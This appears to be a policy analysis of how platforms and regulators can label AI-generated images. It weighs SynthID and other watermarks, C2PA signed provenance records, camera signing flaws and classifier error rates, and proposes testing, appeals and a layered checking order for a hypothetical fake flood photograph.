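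TrustMark's published code lets anyone run the decoder without asking permission or sending a picture to another company. SynthID's secrecy protects the mark better. But to check a possibly confidential picture, a newsroom has to upload it to Google or OpenAI, and a platform may have to rely on a competitor's service. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice can choose either approach.

A watermark that anyone could verify without learning how to attack it would remove this conflict. Google's researchers mention cryptographic signatures as a possible way to build one, but leave this to future work.

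### Who marks images, and who can check them

Google has added SynthID to more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao use it too.

Until October 2026, the general public had no single tool for checking all of these marks. Google's Gemini app could detect only Google's marks, and OpenAI's page could detect only OpenAI's, even though both companies use SynthID (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google had offered a broader tool, SynthID Detector, to journalists and researchers since May 2025. On 7 October 2026 it opened the tool to everyone and said support for Apple would follow soon.

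| Provider | Watermark in its images | Where people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID Detector, Gemini app |
| OpenAI | SynthID | SynthID Detector, OpenAI's page and developer interface |
| Nvidia and Kakao | SynthID | SynthID Detector |
| Meta (Muse Image) | Content Seal | Meta's preview tool |

SynthID Detector is free but requires an account with Google, OpenAI or Apple. A Google representative confirmed to Simons that there was no other way to log in. Google didn't give a reason, though accounts would make it easier to limit how often each person uses the tool.

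Google's checks in Search, Gemini and Chrome together handle more than a million requests a day. That is a tenth of the images that the invented platform receives daily, so checking every upload would require a much larger service. OpenAI has offered automated checks since July 2026 and accepts applications for higher limits, but its checks cover only its own marks.

The Instagram screenshot of the flooded high street probably still contains OpenAI's SynthID watermark, but Meta's tool checks for a different watermark, Content Seal, and would miss it. To detect SynthID, Instagram would have to use OpenAI's interface or obtain decoding from Google, and it would need similar access for every other kind of watermark. Until then, the watermark helps only viewers who become suspicious and upload the picture to a checker.

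In its sample of a positive result, Google says that a file "was made or edited with Google AI" and warns that it may have changed since. Google has said that the detector can highlight the marked parts of an image, which may help when someone has edited one corner of a photograph. But the detector can't show whether an edit changed the photograph's meaning, so a label based on the watermark alone could mislead viewers about pictures such as the one of the kneeling US pilot.

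The tool may find nothing even in an image made by OpenAI's own products. According to OpenAI, the image may predate the marks or come from an unsupported product or export route, or compression, cropping, noise or a change of format may have degraded the watermark.

### Images that nobody marks

The largest gap is images from generators that add no watermark. Anyone can download an open-weight generator, a model whose developer has published its weights, and run it on their own computer. If the accompanying software adds the watermark after generation, the person running it can switch that step off. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used an open watermarking program of this kind, and *SynthID-Image* notes that how widely people use the program is hard to track.

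A mark stored in the weights is harder to leave out, because the model produces marked images without any extra step. Meta's Dist Seal method trains an open model to add the watermark itself. But anyone who has the weights can modify them, so the mark still depends on users not changing the model. Google's researchers acknowledge that watermarks for open models need better security against people with full access to the software.

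Some commercial providers may not mark their images either. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that many image tools have little incentive to adopt such standards. The law can penalize providers within its reach, but a decoder can't detect a violation, because it gives the same result for an unmarked AI image as for a photograph.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero. That is a fair defence of an imperfect watermark, but a decoder's success also depends on how many images carry one. If 95% of watermarks survive until someone checks, providers must mark almost 95% of all AI-generated images for a decoder to catch 90% of them.

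Suppose that coverage is lower, and only 60% of the invented platform's 500,000 AI-generated images a day have a watermark that it can read. Of these marks, 95% survive, and the decoder's false alarm rate is 0.1%. The classifier again misses 10% of AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. In the last row, the platform runs the classifier only on images in which the decoder finds nothing.

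| Method (invented numbers) | AI-generated, labelled | AI-generated, missed | Real, wrongly labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 450,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 83% |
| Decoder only | 285,000 | 215,000 | 9,500 | 97% |
| Decoder, then classifier | 478,500 | 21,500 | 104,400 | 82% |

The decoder makes a tenth as many false alarms as the classifier but misses more than four times as many AI-generated images. Using both catches the most AI-generated images, but the classifier still has to examine nearly all the real photographs, so the number of wrong labels hardly changes. The share of the classifier's labels that are correct falls from 83% to 67%, because the decoder has already caught most of the AI-generated images. A platform could raise the classifier's threshold to reduce wrong labels, but it would then miss more unmarked AI-generated images.

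Watermarks and classifiers do complement each other in one respect. The classifiers that Gushchin and colleagues retrained missed, on average, most images from recent proprietary generators such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but OpenAI and Google, which make those two, add watermarks. Watermarks are least dependable with open-weight generators, which classifier developers can use to produce as many training images as they like.

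Watermarks can largely satisfy the EU's marking duty, but platforms in India and China also have to deal with images that carry no mark. Watermarks can reduce the number of AI-generated images left for the classifier, particularly those from people who use a popular generator and aren't trying to hide that the image is AI-generated. But someone who fakes an image of a flood to keep voters at home doesn't need to remove a watermark or disguise the image's spectrum if they can use a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

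## Can signed provenance metadata replace classifiers?

Signed provenance metadata can identify the generator that made an image and list every later edit. A watermark can also identify the generator, but it can't hold enough data to record the image's history. However, the metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark.

### What a record contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification behind the format, gives the example of a camera that signs a photograph. An image generator follows the same steps:

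1. The software writes statements about the image, such as which tool created it and which edits it has been through.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short string of bits that depends on all the data it covers.
3. It combines hashes of the statements and of the image into a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds that key.

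In simplified form, if H is the hash function, x the image and a the statements, the claim and its signature are

c = (H(x), H(a)) and s = Sign(c)

A reader may receive a different image x′ or different statements a′. The reader's software accepts the record only if

H(x′) = H(x), H(a′) = H(a), and s is a valid signature of c

It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Without this check, anyone could create a key and sign any file under Nikon's name.

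When someone edits the image in software that supports the standard, the software adds a record with a new hash and refers to the previous version as an "ingredient". A file can therefore carry a chain of records that leads back to the camera or generator. C2PA (2025) accepts that the chain may have gaps, because people also edit images in software that doesn't update it.

### Changed, missing and false records

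Suppose someone slightly brightens one pixel in the picture of the flooded high street, using a program that leaves OpenAI's record unchanged. With SHA-256, a common hash function, about half of the hash's 256 bits change. The hash no longer matches the one in the claim, so the reader's software reports that the file has changed since OpenAI signed it. It would give the same warning if someone had replaced a face, because a hash doesn't measure how much of an image has changed.

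If the person takes a screenshot instead, the new file has no record and there is nothing to check.

A record can also have a valid signature but contain false statements. C2PA stresses that its software checks whether a record is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether the record is true. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack used a flaw he had found in a Nikon camera to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Verification software then accepted the picture as a photograph from that camera.

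| What happened | Does the hash match? | Is the signature valid? | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed, record kept | No | Yes | The file has changed since signing |
| Screenshot taken, record lost | Nothing to compare | No signature | Nothing |
| False statement signed with a trusted key | Yes | Yes | A false history appears genuine |

### Removing a record is easier than forging one

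Frequency matching can't make a generated image pass as a photograph that a camera has signed. It works on classifiers because they rely on statistical resemblance, but a hash check requires an exact match. The altered image's hash would need the same 256 bits as the signed photograph's hash. Someone who could try a billion billion variants a second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to find a match by chance. Frequency matching also changes many pixels, so an AI-generated image that kept its own provenance record would no longer match the hash in that record.

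But someone who wants to avoid a label can share a generated image with no provenance record instead of passing it off as a signed photograph. C2PA states in its security guidance that the design does not protect against complete removal of the record. A screenshot removes it in a second, for free, whereas Liu and colleagues had to train a neural network for frequency matching.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a platform would have to treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion to deter people from removing records. This could work only if nearly all photographs had records too. Suppose that on the invented platform with 10 million uploads a day, 500,000 of them AI-generated, 40% of the AI-generated images arrive with a generator's record and 2% of the photographs arrive with a camera's. The images without a record would then include 300,000 AI-generated images and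 9.31 million photographs.

Of the images without a record, 3.1% would be AI-generated, compared with 5% of all uploads. As long as generators add records more often than cameras do, a missing record makes an image slightly less likely to be AI-generated. A platform that labelled every image without a record as suspicious would wrongly label 98% of its photographs.

### Do platforms read the records and keep them?

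Even when nobody tries to hide an image's origin, a provenance record is useful only if platforms check for it. In October 2025, Indicator published its first audit of platform labelling, which covered 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%, while TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

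When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently. Meta's generator still didn't seem to add any, although Meta is on C2PA's steering committee.

The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), found higher rates. On 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU's marking duty took effect, the researchers tested four platforms with 17 files from ten AI tools. Each file showed a person walking down a street, and 15 carried signals that free tools could detect. The researchers uploaded the files from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later.

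| Platform | Images labelled | Videos labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| TikTok | 4 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| X | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| YouTube | Not tested | 5 of 8 |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had labelled only 14% in March, when Indicator tested it using those companies' tools. Five files are too few to measure the improvement, but they suggest that the March result reflected a lack of effort more than a technical limit.

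TikTok's misses are harder to excuse. It failed to label images from Adobe, OpenAI and Runway, even though the images all had Content Credentials that a public tool could verify. TikTok says checking this metadata is one of the ways it detects AI-generated images, and it had joined C2PA's steering committee two months earlier. Reading a signed record doesn't require judging pixels, so it should be the easiest part of a platform's work.

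Some labels can't have come from metadata. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma, although the researchers had found only a visible watermark in it. YouTube had introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, which may explain the label. YouTube lets creators remove this system's labels, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

Most platforms also remove the records. The *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight platforms, and all eight stripped the marker, according to the article text in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. Those tools read watermarks as well as metadata.

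A platform that strips the record may still have read it. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data, but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms also resize and compress uploads, which breaks the match with the original hash. To keep a working record, a platform has to check the original file, process it and sign a new record for the result. TikTok already does something similar by attaching its own signed record to files it has labelled, so the information can stay with a downloaded copy.

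AI labels are less common on material posted outside of tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels, about half the rate in the upload test. Uploaders may have removed the marks or used generators that don't add any. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. The deepfakes in their full sample, which also covered searches for AI content, had a median of 160,000 views.

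### Accurate records and misleading labels

A platform can read a provenance record correctly and still mislead its users. Suppose a photographer photographs a flooded street and uses Photoshop's generative fill to remove a litter bin. Photoshop records the edit, but if the platform reduces that record to a general AI label, viewers can't tell how small the edit was.

Meta reworded its label because of complaints about labels on edits like this, but the new wording, "AI info", hasn't ended the problem. In September 2026, Vít warned in *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, a Czech article about losing trust in real content, that people who had only taken a photograph could still find such a label on it.

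When this happens, the mistake can't be put down to uncertain evidence, as a classifier's mistakes usually are. The record may describe the edit exactly, but the platform discards that description. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that checking tools show where the image was edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the earlier version. A viewer could then see that only the litter bin had been removed.

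People can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Someone who wanted to discredit a photograph of an atrocity could make a trivial AI edit to it so that the platform would apply its AI label, without falsifying any signature.

Unsigned metadata is even weaker, because anyone can write or change it. Some generators use only unsigned metadata. A platform that treats it like a signed record will catch more AI-generated images from honest users, but it will also make it easy for forgers to get a real photograph labeled as AI-generated.

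People whose work gets the wrong label often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine platforms that say they read provenance signals, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when their human-made work was mislabelled as AI-generated.

### Recovering a lost record

A provider can store a copy of an image's provenance record online and put an identifier for the copy in the image's watermark. If the image loses the record, the reader's software decodes the watermark and uses the identifier to look up the copy. C2PA calls this a durable Content Credential.

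For the screenshot of the flooded high street, this would work if the watermark had survived and the provider had stored a copy of the record. Instagram could then learn which tool made the picture and when, which is much more than it could learn from a bare watermark. But the screenshot's pixels differ from the original's, so the hash wouldn't match, and Instagram wouldn't know whether somebody had changed the picture since it was made. A thumbnail in the stored record could help a person compare the screenshot with the original.

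If there is no watermark either, the software can search for the record with the picture's fingerprint. Similar pictures have similar fingerprints, so the search has to accept near matches, and near matches also occur by chance. Suppose that a fingerprint has 64 bits and the software accepts any stored one that differs in at most 10 of them. If the bits of unrelated images behaved like coin tosses, the chance of a false match with one stored fingerprint would be

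P = Σₖ C(64, k) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁸

where k runs from 0 to 10. With a billion stored fingerprints, an unrelated photograph would match about ten of them. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint.

Young and colleagues go further and advise against using fingerprints for public results. They would show the public only an intact signed record or a valid record recovered through a watermark, and leave the less certain signals to forensic investigators. Microsoft helped found C2PA and supports the standard, but its researchers expect advanced attackers, such as those working for states, to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints.

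*From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that some researchers expect records and watermarks to contradict each other. For example, a file might carry both a camera's record and a generator's watermark, and a platform that checks both would need a rule for which to trust.

There is also no single place to look up a stored record. C2PA has defined a common way to query repositories but leaves companies to run them, and in September 2025 its members were still experimenting with ways to find the right one. Recovery could restore many of the records that platforms and screenshots accidentally remove, but it can't help with images from a generator that never wrote a record.

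### Cameras that sign photographs

Another approach is to prove that real photographs are real. A newsroom or platform asks for evidence that a camera took the picture, instead of looking for signs of AI. This evidence could protect the people whom classifiers harm most, such as photographers in war zones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with this feature, Leica's M11-P, to October 2023. Young and colleagues also list Canon and Nikon models and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Apple may follow. In August 2026, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* reported on an unannounced feature in a test version of the iPhone's software that would let users ask Apple's servers to confirm that the phone's camera took a photograph. From 2028, California will require makers of new cameras and phones to give users the option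 to record provenance data.

A camera that supports signing may still produce unsigned photographs. According to Nikon, Z6III owners first had to request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Older cameras don't sign photographs, billions of existing photographs have no signature, and someone who films a disaster will use whatever phone is at hand. Young and colleagues therefore worry that people will dismiss authentic pictures because they lack a provenance record.

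A camera's signature shows only that image data passed through a particular device. The scene could still be staged, or the photograph could be of a screen. C2PA's security guidance also describes an attacker who feeds false data into the camera between the lens and the processor.

### How signing has failed

Nikon's is the best-documented failure. The company added signing to the Z6III in August 2025, and within weeks Horshack showed that the camera would sign images it hadn't taken. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon paused the service and decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

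Heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the falsified images after Nikon revoked the certificate, although revocation should have made software reject images such as the pug picture. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) still found the problem more than six months after the revocation. Adobe's tool marked the signature on an AI-generated image as valid, another approved tool marked it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

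The cause is partly a choice about privacy. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional because the permitted method requires an online query, which can reveal what someone is viewing. C2PA recommends that the signing device fetch proof of the certificate's status and store it in the record, but that proof can't reflect a flaw that somebody discovers later. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that software should instead download complete lists of revoked certificates, which would hide which image a person is checking, but the specification forbids this.

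The researchers found several other weaknesses:

- They replaced the time stamp on a signed image, and approved tools displayed the new date without a warning.
- They changed the location in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location out of the hash, a design that lets people remove it later for privacy.
- A file from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

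The Arizona case seems to contradict the specification, under which a signed photograph's record remains valid indefinitely. C2PA explains that indefinite validity requires a trusted time stamp, which a device has to obtain online. Without one, the record becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. Cameras are often offline, so someone has to add the time stamp later, before the certificate expires.

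None of this broke the underlying cryptography, which Golaszewski and colleagues describe as well tested. The faults are in what the signature covers and how software checks it, and better rules could fix many of them. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. Version 2.3 also lets a certificate show how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues consider this essential, because an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence unless it keeps its key in a protected part of the chip.

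The flaws matter less for labelling AI-generated images than the removal of metadata does, because a wrong date or location doesn't hide the name of the generator. These flaws matter much more when a newspaper or court relies on a signature to accept a photograph as real. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

### What a signature can reveal

Provenance metadata that helps the public trust a photograph can also reveal who took it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, so the footage could expose her even though she never used AI.

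C2PA's records don't have to name anyone, and its rules let people use pseudonyms or remove sensitive statements. But those protections help only people who know that a record exists and what it contains. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats the records as a new source of data for companies to store and use.

Viewers face a risk too, because a record can refer to data on another server, whose operator may be able to log the internet addresses of people who open the record. C2PA's security guidance warns that this could endanger lives in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. Software can avoid the risk by not fetching the data, but the history it shows will then be less complete.

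Exempting signed photographs could still make a classifier less harmful. Suppose the invented platform exempts every photograph with a valid camera record and no AI edits. Wrong labels would fall from 95,000 a day to 93,100 if 2% of photographs qualified, and to 47,500 if half did. But the exemption would give forgers a reason to attack cameras, because a generated image with a valid camera signature, like Horshack's pug, would never reach the classifier.

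## What can a law still ask of a classifier?

Suppose someone generates the picture of the flooded high street with a downloaded model that adds no marks, and posts it the evening before an election without mentioning AI. The platform has no record or watermark to check, so it can only judge the pixels and perhaps ask somebody who knows the street. A legislator has to decide what the platform should do with an uncertain answer.

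EU law leaves much of this unsettled. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) finds it unclear whether the provider or the platform would be liable in a similar case, where somebody strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. If nobody ever marked the picture, there may be no provider whose marks failed.

### Five possible rules

| Rule for an unmarked image | If the classifier misses a generated image | If it flags a real photograph |
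|---|---|---|
| No duty | The image appears unlabelled, as it would anyway | Nothing happens |
| Investigate flagged images | The image appears unlabelled | A reviewer spends time on it |
| Add a "suspected" notice | The image appears unlabelled, and viewers may trust it a little more | Viewers doubt a real event |
| Add a definite AI label | The same | Viewers read that AI made a real picture |
| Remove the image | The same | Nobody sees the photograph |

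The stronger the action, the more certain the platform should be. Let q be the probability that a flagged image is AI-generated, B the benefit of acting on a generated image, and C the harm of doing the same to a real one. Acting does more good than harm when

qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(B + C)

If a "suspected" notice does as much harm on a real photograph as it does good on a generated one, q must exceed 50% for the notice to do more good than harm. If the harm is four times the good for a definite label, q must exceed 80%, and if it is 19 times the good for removal, q must exceed 95%. These ratios are invented, and they would change with the image's subject, since removing a fake evacuation order does far more good than removing a fake sunset.

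On the invented platform with 10 million uploads a day, 83% of flagged images were AI-generated. That is high enough to justify a definite label on the average flagged image, but not its removal. Images that barely cross the classifier's threshold are less likely to be AI-generated, so some of them wouldn't justify a definite label either.

Investigation is the most careful option, but it takes the most staff time. At three minutes an image, checking all 545,000 images flagged each day would take 27,250 hours. If the duty covered only the 1% of uploads that spread most widely, and the same share of them were flagged, checking would take about 270 hours a day, or 34 people working eight-hour days. But by the time a platform learns that an image has spread widely, many people have already seen it.

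China's "suspected" notice is the main working example of a hedged label. Yu Yonghe, who heads the Cyberspace Administration's technology bureau, explained the policy in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu writes that, given platforms' capabilities, the system doesn't require them to detect AI-generated content. It combines users' declarations with the traces that platforms identify. This supports the narrow reading of Article 6(3), that a platform need only label what it finds. Such a duty is hard to enforce, because a platform can reduce what it has to label by checking less carefully.

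Yu reports that major platforms added notices to more than 220 million items in the first four months. That total doesn't show how many notices were based on suspicion or how many were correct. Hedged labels may also become so common that people ignore them. CCIA Europe's *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) describes a December 2025 roundtable that raised this kind of worry about the EU's Code, although the Code doesn't require labels based on suspicion. CCIA Europe represents technology companies, which would have to implement the labels.

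India's rule has no middle category, so a platform that thinks a picture is probably synthetic must either label it as synthetic or publish it without a label.

None of the labelling rules discussed here requires a platform to remove an image just because a classifier flagged it. Under such a rule, the invented platform would delete 95,000 real photographs a day, and people who could have vouched for the photographs would never see them.

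### What a regulator could test

A regulator can't measure a platform's miss rate on live uploads, because nobody knows how many AI-generated images the platform missed. It can test the classifier on images whose origin it knows. The law would need to limit both misses and false alarms, since a platform can avoid all misses by labelling every image and all false alarms by labelling none. Every test would also have to use the platform's actual threshold.

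The EU's Code already requires signatories to test marks by measuring error rates on their own output and on other content, where possible with data they didn't use in development. They must test in realistic conditions, before release and regularly afterwards. But the Code sets no maximum error rate and makes it optional to separate misses from false alarms. For a classifier, a combined error rate could hide a serious problem with either.

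The results should also be separate for each generator. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, 2025) argue for testing many generators with a few images from each. Their collection, from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, has 250 images from each of 43 image generators. The small samples make each result imprecise. If a classifier misses 25 of 250 images, its true miss rate for that generator could plausibly be between 7% and 14%.

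False alarms need larger samples, because an acceptable rate is so much lower. If a classifier flags none of n photographs, its false alarm rate a could still be as high as the value at which such a clean result would occur one time in 20:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so a ≈ 3/n

It therefore takes about 300 photographs classified without a mistake to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A regulator who wanted to show the lower rate for each of ten kinds of photograph, including blurred night scenes, would need about 30,000.

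The regulator could reuse those photographs after compressing, resizing or otherwise editing them, but should report the results for each edit separately. Ricker and colleagues found that compression raised both the average accuracy and the AUC of the classifier AIDE on their main dataset, even though it shifted the scores of both real and generated images towards "real". Someone who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed this shift. Three other classifiers reacted more strongly to WebP compression than to JPEG, so passing a test with one format is weak evidence that a classifier would pass with the other.

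Frequency matching needs its own test because the Code doesn't clearly cover it. The Code's list of alterations includes compression, cropping, screenshots and filming a screen, but the deliberate attacks it lists all target marks. The Code also mentions "filtering", which might cover the simplest kind of matching but not the trained network that Liu and colleagues used. A regulator should test classifiers against one matching method the developer knows and one it doesn't, because Liu and colleagues' retrained classifiers did worse against an unfamiliar evasion method.

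The test images should stay secret too. Roca and colleagues forbid developers to train on their collection but can't prevent it, so they advise anyone buying a detection service not to test the service on that collection.

Civil society groups and governments have begun to ask for common standards, but they haven't proposed error limits. WITNESS's *Response to NIST's AI Standards "Zero Drafts" Pilot Project* (2025), sent to the US standards agency, calls for minimum effectiveness requirements, fairness audits and regular re-evaluation with outside teams. With help from Microsoft and other companies, the UK government is developing a framework for evaluating detection tools, which it announced in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*. According to a UK government case study, the results will set new standards for industry.

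Testing at fixed intervals could leave new generators out for months. The 43-generator benchmark came with a promise of periodic updates, and the latest is from spring 2026, according to Microsoft's page for it. A law could instead require a new test whenever a generator reaches a certain number of users.

Classifiers should also be able to answer "unknown". Roca and colleagues' collection includes real-world cases that WITNESS's experts examined, with a third category, "inconsistent", for those the experts couldn't resolve because of poor quality, heavy compression or missing context. But a platform could use such an answer to hide its failures, so the regulator would need both the miss rate among definite answers and the share of all AI-generated images that appear without a label. For example, if a platform labels 400,000 of 500,000 AI-generated images, passes 20,000 as real and calls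 80,000 unknown, its miss rate among definite answers is below 5%, but 20% of the generated images appear without a label.

### Review and appeals

A human reviewer can't correct the classifier just by looking at the picture again. In Nebioglu and colleagues' test, people recognised little more than half of the restored edits. Reviewers need evidence from outside the image, such as the original file, the frames taken before and after, or another person's photograph of the same scene. WITNESS argues that detection tools don't establish authenticity on their own, and that people have to combine the tools' results with metadata and open-source investigation.

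Existing rules contain little about mistaken labels. Article 10 of China's Measures, in AGORA's translation, forbids harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling, but the Measures provide no way to appeal. India's IT Rules let users complain to a platform's grievance officer and then to a government-appointed appellate committee, but the 2026 amendments add no procedure specifically for mistaken labels.

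Under the EU's Code, anyone who checks a file with a signatory's detection tool can ask for a digitally signed result, which includes a hash of the file, an identifier for the tool and the time. A platform could make appeals easier by giving uploaders a similar receipt with the classifier's version and the reason for the label. Whoever heard the appeal could then see what the platform had relied on.

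Appeals about news photographs also need very short deadlines. Removing every label as soon as someone appeals would be quickest, but forgers would also appeal to get their labels removed. A "disputed" notice during the review would be a reasonable compromise.

### Who should have access to the tools?

A classifier becomes less useful if evaders can test their images against it. Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* therefore recommends tiered rather than open access to detectors. Young and colleagues would give trusted partners a limited number of checks and withhold the confidence score. A plain "real" or "AI-generated" result reveals much less to an evader than a score, which shows whether even a slight change to the image helped.

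According to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*, the first draft of the EU's Code called for providers' detection tools to return confidence scores. The final version omits this provision and lets providers restrict classifier results to verified experts.

In *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Paul Friedl argues that the Code is still too open because it makes detection tools for images, audio and video public by default and restricts access only for text watermarks. Friedl overlooks the exception for classifiers, but the objection does apply to image watermark decoders, which attackers can also exploit.

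WITNESS emphasises the opposite risk, that people who need a tool can't use it. It wants regulators to assess whether tools are affordable and work for people with poor connections or little technical training. Restricted access can address that concern if a small newsroom can get verified as easily as a large one. It is less helpful to a photographer who wants to know why a platform flagged a picture.

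Requiring labels weakens any restriction on access to the classifier's answers, because a platform reveals the answer to the uploader whenever it labels an image or leaves it unlabelled. The uploader can then delete the post and try another version. The platform can limit how many attempts each account gets, but each attempt still reveals an answer.

### Keeping classifiers in the law

Friedl argues that the Code gives up on classifiers too early. Forensic detection can be the only remedy against people who strip marks or use generators that don't add any. Friedl thinks that large providers know the traces of their own systems well enough to help build detectors. Young and colleagues prefer signed records but agree that detectors are the main defence when someone misuses an open-source model. They speculate that proprietary detectors are about 95% accurate on images that come from known generators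 and haven't been altered to fool the detectors.

Retraining strengthens this argument. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers without access to a classifier's inner workings fooled it 41% of the time before the researchers trained it on attacked images, and 2% of the time afterward. A forger who faces a regularly updated classifier needs more skill and time than one who faces no check. If the law didn't require platforms to use classifiers, they could ignore every image that arrived without a mark or a declaration.

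The arguments against relying on classifiers draw on the same experiments. Young and colleagues expect such training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but they cite research in which stronger attacks reduced detection to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. Developers have to keep updating their classifiers, while a forger can wait for a method that works and use it when it matters. The researchers also say that the better a detector usually performs, the more people trust it when it is wrong.

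Liability can make labelling worse even when nobody attacks the classifier. If the law fines a platform for misses but not for false alarms, the platform might lower its classifier's threshold to reduce its fines. Suppose that this cuts its miss rate from 10% to 5% but raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 6%. The platform would then label 25,000 more AI-generated images a day, but also 475,000 more real ones, or 19 more real images for each additional AI-generated one.

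These objections are strongest against rules that treat a classifier's score as final. They are weaker against a rule that uses the score to choose which images a person should examine, because a false alarm then adds a few minutes of work. Evasion remains a problem under either kind of rule.

### One image, from signature to review

A platform can rely less on the classifier by checking stronger evidence first. Young and colleagues start with signed records, then look for watermarks and fingerprints, and use detectors as a last resort. A platform with a labelling duty can also ask the uploader whether the image is AI-generated. The table shows how an order like this applies to the picture of the flooded high street.

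| Check | What a positive result would justify | The flooded high street |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid signature | A definite label for a generator's record, or no label for a camera's record without AI edits | No record |
| 2. Watermark | A definite label that names the provider | No watermark found |
| 3. User's declaration | A label saying that the uploader declared the use of AI | The uploader says it is a photograph |
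| 4. Classifier score | A "suspected" notice | Above the threshold |
| 5. Human review | A definite label, or removal of the notice | A local reporter's photograph shows a dry street |

The second check should become easier, because the European Commission's Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this through a common way to send queries, a shared service, or a public signal in each file that points to the right detector, for example. Young and colleagues would not show the public a watermark result if the file no longer matches its signed record, as with a screenshot. That rule is sensible for confirming that a file is unchanged, but a label that says only that a company's tool made or edited the picture needs less proof.

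The uploader's denial in the third check is weak evidence, but the authorities can act on it later if it is false and the law penalises false declarations.

The first three checks settle the easier cases before the fourth. Suppose that marks and declarations identify 310,000 of the invented platform's 500,000 AI-generated images, and that camera records clear 2% of its photographs. Of the 9.5 million images left, 190,000, or 2%, are AI-generated. With a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier flags 171,000 AI-generated images and 93,100 photographs. A flagged image then has about a 65% chance of being AI-generated. Under the invented costs above, that justifies a "suspected" notice but not a definite label.

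The platform adds the notice and sends the picture to a reviewer because it is spreading just before an election. The reviewer relies on the reporter's photograph, taken within the same hour, to replace the notice with a definite label. If the council had confirmed the flood and other photographs had shown the same scene, the reviewer would have removed the notice.

If the uploader had matched the picture's spectrum to that of photographs and the classifier had missed it, the fourth check would have produced no notice and no review. The platform therefore needs a way to send pictures to reviewers without relying on the classifier's score. When China's rules took effect, Weibo said it was adding a button for reporting unlabelled AI content, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A platform could also review any unmarked news picture that reaches a certain number of viewers. Someone who lives on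 the high street may report the picture within minutes, but other voters will already have seen it without a notice.
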